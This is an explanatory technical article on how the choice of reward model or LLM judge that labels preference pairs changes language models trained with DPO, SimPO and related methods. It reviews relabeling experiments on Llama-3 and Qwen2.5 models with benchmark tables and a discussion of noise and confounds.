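# How much the choice of reward model or judge changes preference-trained language models

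## How a reward model or judge turns sampled answers into training data

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a language model. The model has already learned to continue text from a very large corpus and then been trained on worked examples of answering instructions, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. For preference training, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better and one marked worse, and adjust the model's parameters to make answers like the better one more probable. Human annotators marked the answers in early systems, but another model now usually does this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes most popular preference datasets as synthetic, meaning that a strong language model rates other models' answers and its ratings determine which answer is marked better.

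The model being trained is the *policy*, and the *labeler* is whatever decides which answer is chosen and which is rejected. The labeler may be a *reward model*, which is trained to score or rank answers, a *judge*, which is a general language model prompted to rate or compare them, or a simple rule. For two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took every chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and every rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, without scoring individual answers. Developers can change the labeler and keep everything else the same, but published results disagree about how much this changes the trained policy.

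### From a prompt to a preference pair

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, a paper that introduced a training algorithm of the same name, set out a procedure that is easy to follow step by step:

1. Take the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public collection of roughly 64,000 instructions and questions.
2. Have the model that is about to undergo training write five answers to each prompt, at a sampling temperature of 0.8. Temperature governs how much chance enters the choice of each next word. At zero, the five answers would come out nearly identical.
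3. Score the five answers with PairRM, a small reward model.
4. Keep the highest-scoring answer as *chosen* and the lowest-scoring one as *rejected*, and discard the other three.
5. Train the model on the resulting *preference pairs*, going through them once.

The answers in step 2 are *on-policy*, meaning they come from the model that will learn from them. Meng and colleagues chose this to reduce the mismatch between the text in the training pairs and the text the model tends to produce. Other projects mix sources. In *Tülu 3*, a fully documented open training recipe, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) drew four answers per prompt from a pool of different models and added some prompts where one of the answers came from their own model.

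The rule for selecting the chosen and rejected answers in step 4 is separate from the choice of labeler. Taking the highest- and lowest-rated of five answers gives the widest gap in the labeler's ratings. The Tülu 3 recipe also takes the top answer as chosen, but it picks the rejected one at random from those with a lower rating, so the *quality gap* (how much better the chosen answers are than the rejected ones, on average) tends to be smaller for the same set of answers. Anyone comparing two projects' results is therefore comparing their selection rules as well as their labelers.

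Five answers to a prompt can form twenty different pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer, and the labeler's only influence is to pick one of those pairs. Two labelers may well agree on the best answer but disagree on the worst, and so produce different training pairs.

### What the loss functions take from the labeler

The standard algorithm for learning from such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Suppose every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. Then the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

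$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A difference of 2 gives about 88%.

Before DPO, developers first fitted a reward model to the comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning: the policy wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an optimizer pushed the scores up while a penalty kept the policy close to where it had started. Rafailov and colleagues used a known mathematical fact about that objective. Its best possible policy $\pi$ satisfies

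$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels, and the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model during training. With the prompt left out of the notation, the reward that the policy implicitly gives an answer is

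$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big],$$

and the DPO loss is the average, over all preference pairs, of

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, writes answer $y$ to the prompt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to that copy. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, both measured against the frozen copy. This can happen even if the chosen answer becomes less probable, and Lambert notes that often both answers lose probability, the rejected one more.

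SimPO changes three things. It drops the frozen copy, divides each log-probability by the length of the answer, and adds a constant, $\gamma$. Its loss is again an average over all pairs, this time of

$$\ell_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \gamma\big), \qquad s(y) = \frac{\beta \log \pi_\theta(y)}{|y|}.$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. Each additional token makes a text less probable, so without the division, long answers would score lower just because of their length, and training would inflate the probability of long text to compensate. $\gamma$ is a target margin, the amount by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected one's. $\beta$ in this formula only scales the difference. For the four models in their main experiments, Meng and colleagues chose $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 1.6.

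Neither formula has a place for the labeler's score. The labeler decides which text goes in as $y_w$ and which as $y_l$, and its part ends there. The gradient of the DPO loss, which is the direction of each training step, makes this concrete. Every pair pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a weight of

$$\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big).$$

DPO gives a pair more weight when the policy's own ranking contradicts the label, and it computes that weight only from the policy and its frozen copy. At the first step those two models are identical, so every pair has a weight of exactly one half, whether the labeler rated the chosen answer much better than the rejected one or only slightly better. SimPO's margin $\gamma$ doesn't reflect that difference either, because it is a single constant for the whole dataset.

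This procedure discards the labeler's scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, give the example that a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Two labelers with very different scores therefore produce identical training data if they agree on the top and bottom answer to each prompt. Some methods do keep the scores. Lambert lists variants of DPO that include the size of the preference in the loss, and reinforcement learning uses the reward model's score directly in every update. In plain DPO and SimPO, though, the choice of labeler affects training only through the pairs it selects.

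### How different labelers reach a verdict

PairRM, which Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) describe in *LLM-Blender* under the name PairRanker, compares two answers directly. A text-encoding network reads the prompt and both answers as a single sequence, so it can relate the wording of one answer to that of the other. The network gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores is its confidence that one answer is better than the other. Jiang, Ren and Lin justify this design by arguing that answers from capable models often differ only slightly, and that even people find it hard to grade such answers one at a time.

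Ranking five answers this way takes twenty comparisons, because the network compares each pair in both orders. Its result can change when the two answers trade places, and Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to make it more consistent. By default, an answer's final score is the sum of the network's confidences that it is better than each of the others, minus the sum of the confidences that each of the others is better than it. The score is meaningful only within its group of five, since replacing one answer would shift the scores of the rest.

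ArmoRM, the reward model of Wang and colleagues, scores each answer by itself, and on many attributes at once. It has 8 billion parameters and produces 19 ratings per answer, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, much smaller network, the gate, takes in only the prompt and puts out weights for the ratings, none of them negative and all adding up to one. The idea is that a prompt likely to draw out dangerous answers should put a large weight on safety, while a request for help with mathematics should put it on helpfulness. The final score is the weighted sum

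$$R = g(x)^\top r', \qquad r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}},$$

where $g(x)$ is the gate's list of weights, $r_i$ the rating on attribute $i$, and $r_{\text{verbose}}$ the rating for verbosity. The subtraction is there because most of the attributes turned out to rise with verbosity. Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ so that, on UltraFeedback, the corrected rating no longer correlates with it. Because the gate depends on the prompt alone, all five answers to a prompt face the same weights.

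The Skywork reward models follow the more common design, in which a language model has an extra output that converts its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single score. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight of these models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using only the simple Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. They concentrated on the data, selecting 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. Human annotators verified a small part under a strict protocol. Language models labeled more pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples, and automatic consistency checks extended the selection to the rest.

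A prompted judge needs no special training. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate every answer with a whole number from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, then averaged the four ratings. The average can take only 17 values, so ties are much more likely than with a reward model's continuous score. Alternatively, a judge can compare two answers and pick the better one.

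The raw scores from these labelers are hard to compare. Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the internals of reward models, to measure the gap between the scores of the better and worse answers on the same test pairs. For helpfulness, the typical gap was 6.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 0.08 for ArmoRM, for which the library by default uses the average of 19 attributes instead of the gated score. This 80-fold difference doesn't affect DPO or SimPO, because their training data keep only the order of the answers.

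How often a labeler orders answers correctly does matter, but which labeler scores higher depends on the test. RewardBench, the first standard test, counts how often a labeler gives the higher score to the answer that the test's makers marked as better. Liu and colleagues report that ArmoRM beats GPT-4o on RewardBench, 90.4 to 86.7, but trails it on the average of seven such tests, 67.4 to 70.4. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model averages 79.3 on the same seven. All of these tests measure the labeler, and none measures the policy trained on its labels.

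### Who picks the winner on the chat benchmarks

Researchers mostly evaluate the policy on benchmarks of open-ended conversation, which have no answer key, so a person or a model has to choose between two answers.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares the policy's answer to each question with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of comparisons the policy wins. Because such judges tend to favour longer answers, most papers report the *length-controlled win rate*, a statistical estimate that corrects for length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problem-solving questions. It also uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but its baseline answers come from an older version of GPT-4, and it doesn't correct for length. Meng and colleagues found that a rival algorithm, whose answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's, sometimes scored higher than SimPO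 on Arena-Hard, and they suspected that longer answers score better on the benchmark.

Chatbot Arena is the only one of these benchmarks in which humans judge the answers. Visitors to its website put a question to two models and vote for the answer they prefer, and the votes are combined into a ranking. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a language model judges the answers. If another language model labeled the policy's training pairs, the policy could score well by matching preferences that both models share.

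Small differences on these benchmarks are weak evidence that one policy is better than another. For policies built on Meta's openly available Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on the AlpacaEval 2 win rate and a 95% interval roughly four points wide on Arena-Hard.

### Changing the labeler and nothing else

To isolate the labeler's effect, researchers can have a second labeler mark the same sampled answers, which is known as *relabeling*. They then train a second policy from the same starting point, with the same prompts, selection rule, loss and settings, and compare it with the first. The labels are the only systematic difference between the two runs, and the training data is identical for every prompt where both labelers pick the same chosen and rejected answers.

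Published comparisons do not always meet this standard. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM for one of their models, they also raised $\beta$ from 2.5 to 10 and $\gamma$ from 1.4 to 3, so the difference in SimPO's scores reflects both the new settings and the new labeler. Chance also affects comparisons, because two training runs on identical data rarely produce identical models. Lambert and colleagues measured this variation for supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training. When they changed only the random seed, the average score of their 8-billion-parameter model varied by 0.3 points, and that of their 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6.

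## The case that the labeler drives much of the gain

The best-documented evidence for a large labeler effect is an update that Meng and colleagues added to the SimPO paper in July 2024. They had first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs selected by PairRM, a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters. They then ranked the answers with ArmoRM, which has 8 billion, and trained the model again. SimPO with PairRM's labels raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 18.7 points, from 26.0% to 44.7%, and the switch to ArmoRM came with another 9.0 points, for a win rate of 53.7%. On Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 22.3% to 33.8% with PairRM and to 36.5% with ArmoRM.

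Newer reward models now outperform both of these, and Llama 3 is an old model. The experiment is still useful because it covers nine training algorithms, so readers can check whether the gain is specific to SimPO.

### Nine algorithms, two labelers

Four of the nine algorithms (DPO, SimPO, IPO and R-DPO) learn only from the contrast between the chosen and the rejected answer. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the contrast towards a fixed target, and R-DPO adds a correction for length. RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO also contain a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, as supervised fine-tuning does. KTO learns from individual answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

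In the table, each arrow points from the score with PairRM's labels to the score with ArmoRM's. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics.

| Algorithm | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 22.3 | 68.7 |
| RRHF | 31.3 → 37.9 (+6.6) | 26.5 → 28.8 (+2.3) | 66.1 → 58.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9 → 33.9 (+7.0) | 26.2 → 29.3 (+3.1) | 66.6 → 68.2 |
| DPO | 40.3 → 48.2 (+7.9) | 32.6 → 35.2 (+2.6) | 49.8 → 54.5 |
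| IPO | 35.6 → 46.8 (+11.2) | 30.5 → 36.6 (+6.1) | 58.2 → 56.3 |
| CPO | 28.9 → 34.1 (+5.2) | 28.8 → 30.9 (+2.1) | 67.4 → 67.8 |
| KTO | 33.1 → 34.1 (+1.0) | 26.4 → 27.3 (+0.9) | 57.0 → 66.4 |
| ORPO | 28.5 → 38.1 (+9.6) | 25.8 → 28.2 (+2.4) | 64.6 → 66.7 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 → 48.0 (+6.9) | 33.1 → 35.1 (+2.0) | 43.9 → 53.0 |
| SimPO | 44.7 → 53.7 (+9.0) | 33.8 → 36.5 (+2.7) | 50.7 → 55.7 |

Every algorithm scored higher on both chat benchmarks with ArmoRM's labels than with PairRM's. On AlpacaEval 2, the gain averaged 7.2 points and ranged from 1.0 for KTO to 11.2 for IPO. DPO with ArmoRM's labels scored 48.2, which is 3.5 points more than SimPO with PairRM's, and IPO and R-DPO with ArmoRM's labels also beat that SimPO score. A developer using DPO and PairRM would therefore have gained more by replacing the reward model than by switching to SimPO.

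Better labels didn't make up for every difference between algorithms, though. The four algorithms with the supervised term scored at most 38.1 with ArmoRM's labels, below the 40.3 that DPO scored with PairRM's.

On AlpacaEval 2, most of the gains are larger than the noise. If the ArmoRM runs vary as much as the PairRM runs (a standard deviation of up to about 1.4 points), the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2 points, and every gain except KTO's is more than twice that. The Arena-Hard gains are less convincing because the margins of error are wider. A difference there needs to be close to 3 points to stand out, and only IPO and SLiC-HF clearly reach that. SimPO's gain of 2.7 points is borderline. All nine algorithms moved in the same direction, which supports a real effect, but they shared the same labels and test questions, so they are not nine independent experiments.

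Longer answers don't explain the AlpacaEval result, because seven of the nine policies wrote shorter answers on that benchmark after training on ArmoRM's labels. The exceptions are DPO and R-DPO, whose answers on Arena-Hard also grew by about 15%. Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length, so part of their gain there may come from writing more. ArmoRM's penalty for verbosity also resembles the correction in the length-controlled win rate, so its labels may train policies to do well on that metric in particular. The average gain is 7.2 points in length-controlled win rate and 5.6 in raw win rate.

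Meng and colleagues also used a third chat benchmark, MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 models grade answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. SimPO got the same grades with either labeler. This is weak evidence against a labeler effect, because Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench separates training methods poorly in general.

They also concluded from the update that the differences between algorithms become less pronounced with a strong starting model and better preference data. Their evidence is that DPO caught up with SimPO on the raw AlpacaEval win rate, at 47.5, and that DPO, IPO and R-DPO all scored about the same on Arena-Hard. The differences did shrink among some of the leading algorithms, especially IPO, but not across the table as a whole. Better labels improved all the algorithms, but the choice of algorithm still mattered. SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO grew from 4.4 to 5.5 points,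 and the gap between the best and worst algorithm grew slightly, from 17.8 to 19.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0 to 9.3 on Arena-Hard.

### What happened to mathematics

GSM8K has an answer key, so its scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. Seven of the nine algorithms did better on it with ArmoRM's labels, while the other two, RRHF and IPO, did worse. The largest improvements, for KTO and R-DPO, were about nine points.

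However, none of the eighteen policies matched the starting model's 68.7. SimPO lost 18 points in mathematics with PairRM's labels and 13 with ArmoRM's. So ArmoRM's labels reduced the damage from preference training but didn't improve on the starting model's mathematics. Meng and colleagues observe that algorithms with a supervised term keep their mathematical performance, but in their own results RRHF, which has such a term, fell to 58.7 with ArmoRM's labels.

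The mathematics scores are also a reason for some caution about what "better labels" means. IPO had the largest chat gain but its GSM8K score fell, while KTO had the smallest chat gain and recovered almost all of its mathematics performance. A training run that changes the policy less would produce KTO's pattern whatever the quality of the labels. Meng and colleagues later got a similar trade-off for SimPO just by varying the learning rate.

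ArmoRM's advantage is more consistent across a broader set of tests. Meng and colleagues averaged GSM8K with five other tests, which cover general knowledge, science questions, common sense, pronoun resolution and truthfulness. The average was higher with ArmoRM for all nine algorithms, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. The gains are small next to those on AlpacaEval 2 and are reported without error bars, but a judge's preferences can't explain them because all six tests are scored against answer keys.

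### Did only the labels change?

Meng and colleagues also raised SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$ when they changed the labeler, and the loss formula shows why this could matter. Let $\Delta$ be the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. SimPO then gives a pair the weight

$$\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta).$$

This is how the weight falls as the policy learns to separate the two answers:

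| $\Delta$ | Weight with $\beta = 2.5$, $\gamma = 1.4$ | Weight with $\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

With the new settings, SimPO nearly ignores a pair once the policy has learned it and trains mainly on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly or only just ranks correctly, whereas with the old settings it keeps training on both kinds. This difference alone could easily make two runs on identical labels produce different policies.

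There is also direct evidence that the change helps. Meng and colleagues tried only 2.0 and 2.5 for $\beta$ in their main experiments, but they report in a footnote that a value as high as 10 works better in some settings, such as Llama-3-Instruct. They don't specify which labels they used. If they saw the improvement with PairRM's labels, then 44.7 understates what SimPO can do with PairRM, and the labeler's effect is smaller than 9.0 points. Running SimPO on PairRM's labels with $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$ would settle this, but they don't report such a run.

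The other eight algorithms don't have SimPO's $\gamma$, yet they gained 6.9 points on average, which limits how much this objection can explain. But Meng and colleagues list the new settings only for SimPO, and they may have retuned the others as well.

*AlphaPO* (2025), which introduced a variant of SimPO with an adjustable reward curve, repeated the swap on the same Llama model and listed the settings. The length-controlled win rate rose from 39.2 to 47.2 for DPO, from 42.1 to 51.7 for SimPO, and from 45.4 to 53.0 for the new variant. On Arena-Hard the gains were again small, between 1.4 and 2.6 points. SimPO's $\beta$ changed in the same way as before, so its result has the same weakness. The DPO result is more informative because $\beta$ stayed at 0.01 and the only listed setting that changed was the learning rate, which fell from $7 \times 10^{-7}$ to $3 \times 10^{-7}$. A lower learning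 rate usually changes the policy less, so it isn't an obvious source of an eight-point gain. Still, even this comparison is between two separately tuned runs.

Tuning separately for each label set can be reasonable, because the best settings may differ and someone choosing a labeler wants to know how good a policy each one can produce. The comparison is fair if the search for good settings was equally wide both times. There's no particular reason to doubt that for DPO, but there is for SimPO, because the better value of $\beta$ lay outside the range that Meng and colleagues first searched.

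The repeat also gives a rough idea of how much these scores vary between research groups. The four directly comparable scores (DPO and SimPO, each with both labelers) are 1.0 to 2.7 points lower in *AlphaPO* than in the SimPO paper. Changing the labeler shifts DPO's score by about 8 points in both papers, well outside that range.

Meng and colleagues may also have sampled new answers when they changed the reward model. They write of switching the reward model that ranks the data, which implies that they ranked the same answers again, but they never say so. Their two published datasets each have about 61,800 rows, but the sizes could match either way because both datasets take their prompts from UltraFeedback. Comparing the answers in the two datasets would show whether they sampled new ones.

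Fresh answers would weaken the inference less than the new settings would. If they came from the same model at the same temperature, luck in the sampling would largely average out over some 60,000 prompts. A change in the sampling procedure would be a bigger problem. A higher temperature, for instance, could make the answers more varied and widen the quality gap. *AlphaPO* makes this explanation unlikely. It describes sampling five answers to each prompt and ranking those five with both reward models, and it reports nearly the same gains.

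The labeler's effect in this experiment is still substantial after these checks. The DPO figure of about 8 points estimates it better than SimPO's 9.0 because fewer other things changed along with the labeler.

### Five labelers for one Qwen model

A result from swapping two reward models may not generalize. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares five labelers on a different policy, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experimenters took prompts from real chatbot conversations and sampled two answers to each from the policy. Each labeler scored the answers, and the experimenters used DPO to train a separate copy of the policy on each labeler's pairs.

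Two of the labelers were reward models: ArmoRM and an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters. The other three all relied on the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and differed in how the experimenters asked it for scores:

- In the UltraFeedback style, the judge rated each answer on four general qualities, as GPT-4o did for Tülu 3.
- For a single score, the judge gave each answer an overall mark from 0 to 100. The experimenters sampled 25 marks and took the mean.
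- For the checklist method, which the paper proposes, a model first wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements for the particular prompt. The judge scored the answer on each requirement, and small programs checked those that code can verify exactly, such as whether a certain word appears.

Two benchmarks in the table measure how well a policy follows detailed instructions. IFEval uses requirements that a program can check, and InFoBench breaks each instruction into separate requirements.

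| Labeler for DPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.2 | 51.3 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork, 27 billion | 41.5 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM | 38.1 | 50.8 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Judge, UltraFeedback style | 38.7 | 52.8 | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| Judge, single score | 33.4 | 51.0 | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Judge, checklist | 37.1 | 54.6 | 78.6 | 84.1 |

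On AlpacaEval, the policies trained with the best and worst labelers are 8.1 points apart, which is more than the 5.3 points gained by training with the best one. Training with the single-score judge left the policy worse than it was before preference training, so whether DPO helped this model depended on the labeler.

The three rows for the judge are perhaps the most surprising. Labels from the same 72-billion-parameter model led to scores of 33.4, 37.1 and 38.7, depending mainly on the form of the question. The experimenters also used a different minimum learning rate for the UltraFeedback style, because it gave a slightly stronger result. A judge's size or general ability is evidently not enough to predict how useful its labels will be.

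In one example from the paper, a user asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting. One answer is correct, and the other is a jumble of fragments in several languages. The single-score judge gave both 100 points. With the checklist, the same judge gave the correct answer 95.2 and the jumble 0. The experimenters trained only on the 40% of pairs with the widest score gaps, so a tie would exclude this pair even though the difference in quality is obvious. The Skywork model instead exaggerated a difference, scoring two acceptable sentences containing the word "dense" at 33.1 and 8.0.

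The filter also complicates the comparison because each labeler kept its own 40% of the pairs, so the five policies trained on different selections of prompts as well as different labels. A developer who used the labelers this way would get the differences in the table, but those differences don't come from relabeling alone. The swap from PairRM to ArmoRM was cleaner in this respect, since Meng and colleagues' selection rule keeps one pair for every prompt. But the labelers here had less to choose from, because each prompt had only two answers and they could only decide which one won.

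The paper gives a single score for each labeler, without error bars, and notes that its models showed moderate variance on IFEval. Comparing five labelers rather than two also makes a large gap between the best and worst more likely to arise by chance. If all five were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the best and worst would be about 3 points apart on average. The 8.1-point gap on AlpacaEval is well beyond that, but the 4.0-point gap on IFEval is not clearly larger than chance would produce.

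No single labeler was best on every benchmark. Skywork's labels gave the best results on both chat benchmarks, but they lowered the IFEval score. On FollowBench, which adds constraints to an instruction one at a time, they reduced the share of fully satisfied instructions from 71.4% to 69.5%, while the checklist labels raised it to 75.3%. A large labeler effect therefore doesn't mean that one ranking of labelers holds for every benchmark.

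### Labelers that write their own criteria

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, extended this comparison on the same Qwen policy. Their labeler, Rubric-ARM, has two 8-billion-parameter models, one that writes a list of criteria for the prompt and one that compares two answers using that list. They trained the two models alternately with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched the labels in existing preference data. An earlier labeler, Rubric-RM, has the same two parts but learned only by imitating examples.

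DPO on Rubric-ARM's labels brought the policy to 42.5 on AlpacaEval and 57.8 on Arena-Hard. Both scores are higher than any in the five-labeler comparison, and they widen the gap with the single-score judge to 9.1 and 6.8 points. This swing looks larger than the one in the SimPO paper, but Xu and colleagues didn't train all of these policies themselves. They copied the five labelers' scores from the checklist paper, so those scores don't come from an independent experiment. They also filtered pairs differently from the checklist paper, keeping a pair only if the verdict stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

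Even scores aren't fully comparable between papers. When Xu and colleagues re-evaluated published checkpoints on InFoBench, the starting model scored 76.0 instead of 78.1, and the policy trained with checklist labels scored 81.5 instead of 84.1. These changes involved no training, so differences of 2 or 3 points between rows from different papers mean little.

Their own runs give a better comparison. They used iterative DPO, which repeats the cycle of sampling answers, labeling them and training, with three different labelers:

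| Labeler for iterative DPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 39.2 | 38.9 | 51.1 | 79.5 |
| Rubric-RM | 42.0 | 50.1 | 56.3 | 79.4 |
| Rubric-ARM | 44.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 80.8 |

The length-controlled scores span 4.8 points, about half of SimPO's gain from the switch to ArmoRM. The difference on Arena-Hard is 7.7 points, much larger than the 2.7 points for Llama. The raw AlpacaEval scores are 13.1 points apart, but much of that probably reflects longer answers, since the length correction removes more than half of it. These tables have no error bars either.

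In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues used the labeler during reinforcement learning, where it judges new answers throughout training. They compared Rubric-ARM with RM-R1, a reward model that reasons in text before giving a verdict. The policy's average score on three benchmarks (IFEval, AlpacaEval and IFBench, another test of instruction-following) rose from 46.8 to 52.3 with RM-R1 and to 55.4 with Rubric-ARM. Training with RM-R1 therefore raised the average by 5.5 points, and using Rubric-ARM instead raised it by another 3.1.

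### How large the swings are

The table below compares the experiments by length-controlled AlpacaEval score. The last column gives the difference between the best and worst labelers in each experiment.

| Experiment | Policy and algorithm | Labelers | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 2 | 7.9 |
| *AlphaPO* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 2 | 8.0 |
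| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO | 5 | 8.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, iterative DPO | 3 | 4.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reinforcement learning | 2 | 2.1 |

Swings of around 8 points also occur outside the 2024 experiment, but the three largest all depend on a labeler with a clear weakness, either the very small PairRM or the judge that gave full marks to gibberish. Without the single-score judge, the range in the checklist paper falls from 8.1 to 4.4 points, close to what Xu and colleagues found for iterative DPO. ArmoRM, the UltraFeedback-style judge and the checklist judge are only 1.6 points apart, which is within the noise.

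*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) describes RewardAgent, a labeler that combines a reward model with checks for factual accuracy and instruction-following. The researchers sampled eight answers to each of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts from a 7-billion-parameter policy, labeled them with either RewardAgent or ArmoRM, and trained on the labels with DPO. RewardAgent's labels generally gave better policies, mostly on factual questions and instruction-following, where its checks provided information that ArmoRM lacked.

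*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an online form of DPO, in which the policy keeps producing new answers for labeling. PairRM labeled the answers in one version, and a discriminator trained for the purpose labeled them in another. The two versions did about equally well on AlpacaEval 2 over three rounds. Replacing PairRM therefore produces a large gain only if the new labeler is better at picking out the answers the policy can learn from.

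## The case that any competent labeler will do

Other relabeling experiments have found much smaller differences. Lambert and colleagues ran one while choosing a judge for Tülu 3. They took 10,000 random UltraFeedback prompts with a fixed set of answers, had five judges label the answers, and used DPO to train a separate model on each judge's preference pairs.

| Judge | Average of 12 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K |
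|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 20.6 | 60.4 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 21.5 | 59.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 20.6 | 59.9 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 21.4 | 60.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 18.6 | 58.2 | 74.8 |

The averages are within 0.7 points of each other. Lambert and colleagues concluded that the judges perform similarly, and they chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap per request and fast for large numbers of requests. Part of the 0.7-point gap is probably chance, since changing only the random seed also shifts averages like these.

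Scores on AlpacaEval 2 varied more, from 18.6 to 21.5. This 2.9-point range is hard to see in the average because AlpacaEval 2 is one of twelve benchmarks, so it changes the average by only about 0.24. But the low score belongs to a single judge, Llama 3.1 70B, and the other four are within 0.9 points of each other. Even the full range is weak evidence of a real difference, because noise on this benchmark would produce a range of about that size among five equally good labelers.

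The test is small, though. Lambert and colleagues' final mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model has about 271,000 pairs, and they found that more unique prompts give better models. They also list no score for the model before this training, so it's unclear how much the training improved it. In their comparison of training algorithms, the best run on UltraFeedback gained only 1.6 points. If the gain here was similar, a 0.7-point difference between judges would be a large part of it.

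### A labeler that never reads the answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) replaced the judge with a rule that always chose the larger model's answer. They had two small models, the 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, answer each of the Tülu 3 prompts. They then used DPO on these pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Tülu 3 model before preference training.

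The policy's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training the same starting model on the official Tülu 3 data, which has answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0. Geng and colleagues estimate that the GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000.

That comparison changes both the answers and the labels. To isolate the labels, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the Qwen pairs with the Tülu 3 method. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them, so the second training run swapped the preferred and rejected answers in about one pair in five.

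| Benchmark | Starting model | Larger model wins | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.2 | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 57.7 | 62.4 |
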